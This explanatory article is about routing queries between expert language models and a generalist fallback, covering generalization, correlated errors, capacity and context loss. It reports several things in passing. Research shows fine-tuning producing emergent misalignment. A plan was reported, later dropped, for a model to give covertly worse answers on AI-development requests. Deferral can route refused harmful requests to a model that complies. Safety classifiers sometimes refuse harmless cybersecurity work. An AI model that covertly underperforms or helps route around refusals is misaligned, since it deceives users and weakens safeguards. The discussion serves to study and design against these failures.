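The best-known failure of a deployed router seems to have been caused by an outage. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had been out of action for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also promised changes to how the router chose between the models, and within days OpenAI let users choose the fast or the reasoning model themselves. On Altman's account, the failure is not evidence about how routers handle unfamiliar queries.

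### New queries and new models

Papers on routing use "generalization" to mean either handling new kinds of query (new rows in the table of training results) or handling new models (new columns). A router can be good at one and poor at the other.

Huang and colleagues tested how their router handles models it was not trained on. The router reads a written description of each model and can call up to three models in turn before returning an answer. After training, they replaced the three models it had used most with three new ones, without retraining it. The average score fell from 59.32% to 53.97%, while a router retrained on the new pool reached 60.61%. The original router used one of the new models for 98% of queries, almost as often as the retrained one did, so its lower score probably came from picking the wrong new model for many queries. The queries came from the same benchmarks throughout,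 so the test doesn't measure how the router handles unfamiliar topics.

Lai and Ye (2026) attempt both with RouteFM, described in *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere*. They trained one router on 1.73 million recorded results from four collections, changing the task and the pool of models from one training round to the next. They also removed the models' names, so the router identifies each model only by its past results. For each candidate, the router receives some past queries with the scores and relative costs of that model's answers. It summarizes these into a profile, compares the profile with the new query, and then compares the candidates with one another. A developer can therefore add a model by supplying a few of its scored answers.

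They tested RouteFM on MMR-Bench, a benchmark that includes images and that they had left out of training. The table gives the average quality of the chosen model's answers on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Scored answers supplied per model | RouteFM | Best other method | Context-Mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73.23 | 71.00 | 70.67 |
| 16 | 74.57 | 73.38 | 73.11 |
| 32 | 74.87 | 74.33 | 74.33 |
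| 64 | 75.04 | 74.40 | 74.40 |
| 40% of each dataset | 76.14 | 76.07 | 75.76 |

With eight answers per model, RouteFM was 2.23 points ahead of the best alternative. Some of this lead came from pretraining. In a separate comparison, the pretrained network, which had not been trained on labeled data from the new benchmark, scored 1.08 points higher than the same network trained only on that data.

The last column gives the comparison with Context-Mean, which, as its name suggests, appears to pick the model with the best average on the supplied answers, whatever the query is. With 32 or 64 answers per model, no router except RouteFM beat it. Two routers matched it to four decimal places at every size, which is probably another case of collapse. RouteFM's lead over it shrank from 2.56 points to 0.38 as the number of answers grew. An operator with a few dozen graded answers from a new kind of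 traffic can get most of the benefit routers currently offer by using the model that did best on those answers.

RouteFM also needs those answers to come from the new traffic. If a law firm starts taking tax questions, an operator with three experts and a generalist would have a modest amount of grading to do: 32 answers, eight per model. But when the first query of a new kind arrives, such as a request for a dumpling recipe, the operator has no answers to grade yet. The held-out results suggest that the safest choice for such a query is the model with the best overall record, which in most systems will be the generalist.

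## How the fallback model itself can fail

The generalist is usually the best choice for a kind of query that nobody has graded, but it can still fail. It may have no more knowledge of the subject than the experts, or it may make the same mistake as the expert it replaces. The handover can also go wrong, for instance if the generalist receives the latest message without the earlier conversation.

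### Queries that the generalist doesn't know either

Many queries unlike the law expert's training data, such as the dumpling recipe, are ordinary for a general model, but some are unlike the training data of every model in the system. A lawyer may ask about a code in the firm's filing system, or about a drug that regulators approved after the generalist's training ended. Unless the system supplies the relevant documents, the generalist lacks the information to answer reliably.

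Deferred traffic can also be harder than average. A detector that relies on the expert's confidence picks out queries that the expert finds difficult, and the reasons are often the same for any model: a missing detail, an obscure fact or garbled text. Suppose 80% of all queries are easy and 20% are hard, and the generalist is right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 85%. If the detector flags 5% of the easy queries and 60% of the hard ones, it defers 16% of the traffic, and three quarters of that is hard. The generalist's accuracy on the deferred queries is then

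$$0.25\times0.95+0.75\times0.45=0.575.$$

A benchmark with the original mix of queries would overstate the fallback's accuracy by 27.5 points. The size of this error depends on the signal used to defer queries. A distance score that flags recipes because they aren't about law may send the generalist many easy questions, which would make the error smaller. An operator can measure the fallback's accuracy on deferred queries only by grading a sample of them.

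The generalist has no other model to defer to, so Chow's original rule applies again, with a fixed penalty for sending a query to a person. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for using a person's time, the generalist should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 70%. With the numbers above, the average penalty would be 0.425 if the generalist answered every deferred query, 0.30 if a person answered them all, and about 0.24 if the generalist answered the easy ones and a person answered the hard ones. An operator who relied on the benchmark score of 85% would see no reason to involve a person, because 85% is above the 70% threshold.

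Asking the user for missing information often takes even fewer resources. If someone asks "Is my contract fair?" without attaching the contract, the useful response is to ask for it. Whether 10 mg of methotrexate a day was too much depends partly on what the doctor prescribed it for, so asking the lawyer about that may help more than a confident answer from any of the models.

The generalist needs some signal to know when to do this, and its training data are so broad that unfamiliar text is hard to recognize. When Hofmann and colleagues treated the Pile as familiar text, their best detector still accepted more than half of the foreign text. Strong models don't necessarily abstain on their own either. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 tends to answer even when it is uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate to 50% in tests by the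 benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. (That company calculates the rate over the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong.)

### When the generalist repeats the expert's mistake

Deferral corrects an error only if the generalist gets right what the expert got wrong. Let $e$ and $g$ be the error rates of the expert and the generalist, and let $r$ be the correlation between their errors, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. By the definition of correlation,

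$$P(\text{both wrong})=eg+r\sqrt{e(1-e)\,g(1-g)}.$$

If the errors are independent, $r=0$ and only the first term remains. In practice, $r$ is usually well above zero. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave 500 calculation problems to five models and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models.

Suppose the expert is wrong on 30% of queries and the generalist on 20%. The third column of the table is for a perfect detector, which defers exactly the queries the expert gets wrong. The fourth is for a detector that defers 80% of the queries the expert gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right, regardless of whether the generalist would get them right.

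| Correlation $r$ | Generalist's accuracy on the expert's errors | System accuracy, perfect detector | System accuracy, imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| 0.38 | 57% | 87.0% | 82.2% |
| 0.65 | 40% | 82.1% | 79.3% |

In the last row, both models are wrong on 17.9% of queries, only the generalist is right on 12.1%, and only the expert is right on 2.1%. The imperfect detector gains 0.8 × 12.1 points and loses 0.2 × 2.1 points, so accuracy rises by 9.3 points, from the expert's 70% to 79.3%. If the models' errors were independent, it would rise by 16.4 points. Sending every query to the generalist would give 80%, so the only remaining reason to use the expert would be to save money.

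So the most accurate generalist isn't always the best fallback. A model with 76% accuracy and a correlation of 0.38 with the expert would correct 51% of the expert's errors, compared with 40% for the 80%-accurate model in the last row. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models the same dependence for ensembles that combine their members' answers, using a separate correlation for each pair of models.

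*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among the 71 models on Helm, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among the 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

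This doesn't measure how often a generalist would correct an expert, but it matters for a system that checks answers by comparing the two models, because both can give the same wrong answer. If the law expert and the generalist both wrongly call the methotrexate dose safe, the comparison falsely reassures the operator.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the difference between the two measures. When several of its 15 models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though lucky guesses inflate that figure. It still suggests that some model in the pool could often have corrected the error, but it is difficult to know which one to ask.

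Correlated errors seem most likely when the expert and the generalist share a base model, because both can inherit the same mistake from pretraining. Several adapters on one base model can share mistakes for the same reason. Using the base model as the fallback is still attractive to an operator with LoRA experts, because switching the adapter off provides a generalist that needs no extra memory.

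The evidence is mixed on whether models with shared origins are more likely to make the same errors. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared architecture raised this agreement by 7.6 points and a shared developer by 6.6. On Helm, a Llama model that handles images and a related text-only model agreed on 97% of their joint errors, but a Google model and a Writer model agreed on 99.87%, with no relationship that the researchers knew of. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. In the paper's regression for Helm, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of joint errors. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points.

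Other tests also suggest that using a different supplier for the fallback offers weak protection. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since any sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between answers from different models. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models of the same family than between models of different families.

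A faulty answer key could produce some of this correlation by marking several models wrong for the same correct answer. The study of estimates flagged 5.5% of its items as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, but removing those items changed the models' mean errors only slightly.

None of these tests pairs a fine-tuned expert with its own base model, so the size of that effect is unknown. An operator who already grades both models on a sample of live queries can estimate it by counting the queries that both models get wrong.

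### Experts with weaker safety training

Developers of general chat models usually train them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning an expert can undo some of this training, even when the expert and the fallback started from the same weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning made models less likely to refuse requests they would previously have declined. It distinguishes this from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on a much wider range of subjects.

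Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025 after training models to write insecure code, and later experiments reproduced it with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and the share of misaligned answers in its evaluation rose from 0.0% to 40.7%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the effect occurs across model families and sizes, even with rank-1 LoRA adapters, the smallest possible.

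The misbehavior is broad but uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned its answers to those prompts would be afterward. A developer might use such predictions to decide which subjects to test first.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that broad misalignment depends on a small set of directions in the model's activations, which it interprets as representing a persona. Removing these directions from every forward pass during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of judged answers to 0.0% and made answers more coherent. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. This is strong evidence that the persona directions matter in the model tested, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still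 describes the reason for such broad generalization as contested.

The experiments used deliberately harmful training data, so they don't imply that a law expert trained on sound legal answers would become misaligned. The risk is more plausible if the data contain bad advice that nobody noticed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, which helps separate emergent misalignment from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

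For routing, the main problem is that the misbehavior appears outside the expert's domain, so a developer who tests the law expert's safety on legal questions may find nothing wrong. The flaw stays hidden as long as the detector sends other queries to the generalist, but if it misses one, the user gets an answer from a model that nobody tested on that subject. A missed out-of-domain query is therefore a possible safety failure as well as a likely loss of accuracy, and developers should also test experts on harmful requests from outside their domain.

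Deferral can also weaken a refusal. If the medicine expert declines to explain how to poison someone and the system treats this as low confidence, it sends the request to the generalist, which gives the user a second chance at a harmful answer. The opposite happened in Kassem and colleagues' test, where a router sent harmful requests to a weaker model that complied with all of them. An operator can reduce the risk of deferring a refusal by recording safety refusals separately from abstentions for lack of knowledge, and letting only abstentions trigger an ordinary handover.

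### Losing context and running out of capacity

A conversation is harder to hand over than a single query. After the generalist answers a lawyer's question about methotrexate, the lawyer might write, "And if he had kidney problems?" That message doesn't mention the drug or the dose. If the router receives only that message, it may choose the wrong model, and even the right model can't answer without the earlier messages.

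Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes several of these problems in a fallback built for safety reasons. Any system that changes models partway through a conversation can have them. One Claude model often can't use another's stored reasoning, so the interface drops it. If a streamed answer stops partway, the fallback model continues from the text written so far. Without streaming, it starts again and doesn't receive the partial answer.

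Switching models also adds cost. A prompt cache stores the work a model has already done on a conversation, so the model doesn't have to process the whole text at every turn. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that each model has its own cache, so the new model has to process and store the conversation from the beginning, which costs more than reading an existing cache. Anthropic refunds this extra cost on most fallback requests, but the operator of an expert system would normally pay it.

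A system can limit repeated switching by staying with the fallback. Anthropic's service records which model took over a conversation and sends later requests directly to that model for about an hour, although Anthropic doesn't guarantee this. In an ensemble of experts, this would keep the question about kidney problems with the generalist, but it would also keep the next contract question there, even though the law expert would be the better choice. Routing each message separately avoids that error but creates more chances to lose the subject of the conversation.

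Deferrals can also arrive in bursts. With the detector from the worked example on deferral, 1,000 queries produce 114 deferrals when 2% of traffic is foreign and 240 when 20% is. A generalist with capacity for 150 could handle the first load but would fall 90 queries short on the second. The operator then has to make users wait, turn some away, or let the expert answer queries that the detector has flagged. In Anthropic's service, an overloaded fallback model doesn't run, and the user gets the original refusal. The guide therefore tells developers to plan the fallback's capacity for the volume of refusals they expect.

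Ordinary monitoring can miss such failures. A refusal from Claude arrives as a successful response, so a dashboard that counts server errors doesn't count it. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alarm when the gap between them grows. The operator of an expert ensemble could likewise count deferred queries and generalist answers, and raise an alarm when that gap grows.

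### What triggers a switch in ChatGPT and Claude

In the cases described here, OpenAI and Anthropic move conversations to another model because of safety concerns, not because the queries are unfamiliar. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The router that had been down on GPT-5's launch day would decide which conversations to send.

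OpenAI soon changed where it sent some users' sensitive conversations. In an October 2025 overview of its safety work, OpenAI (2025) said that these conversations would go to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning. OpenAI confirmed that month, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that it had rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

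In the same post, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, and acknowledged that detecting a useful share of rare cases means accepting false positives. As with rare foreign queries, most of the messages a router flags could therefore be false alarms, and many switches may affect people who are not in distress.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI did not tell ChatGPT users when it switched models unless they asked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that routing worked message by message, that switches were temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A user who has learned how far to trust one model may then apply that judgment to another model's answers. In an expert system, a lawyer could mistake the generalist's answer about methotrexate for the medicine expert's.

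When safeguards block a request to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, the app runs it on Claude Opus 4.8, displays a notice and labels the answer with the model's name, according to company text quoted by Constellation Research. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Anthropic had planned for Fable 5 to give subtly worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that appeared to be about developing frontier language models. After strong criticism, the company replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

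The phrase "with fallback" has a similarly narrow meaning for Claude Opus 5.5, which Artificial Analysis listed under that label in September 2026. Opus 5.5 has safety classifiers that can decline a request in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. If the developer has turned fallback on, the declined request goes to another Claude model. Anthropic permits Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks for Opus 5.5. Only a safety classifier's decision triggers the switch, not an overloaded server or an unfamiliar question.

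The switch also serves a different purpose from the deferral rule. Anthropic says safeguards depend on what each model can do, so a flagged request may go to a less capable model. Harmless requests can trigger the classifiers too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards while the company works to reduce false positives. A cybersecurity specialist may therefore get answers from the fallback more often than other users.

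A score "with fallback" describes a combination of models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, and scored 53% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. Opus 4.8 therefore contributed at most 9 of those 53 points. On tests where evaluators counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately, Fable 5's standing fell considerably. According to *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute's testing software, Inspect, records which model produced each answer, so evaluators can separate the models' contributions.
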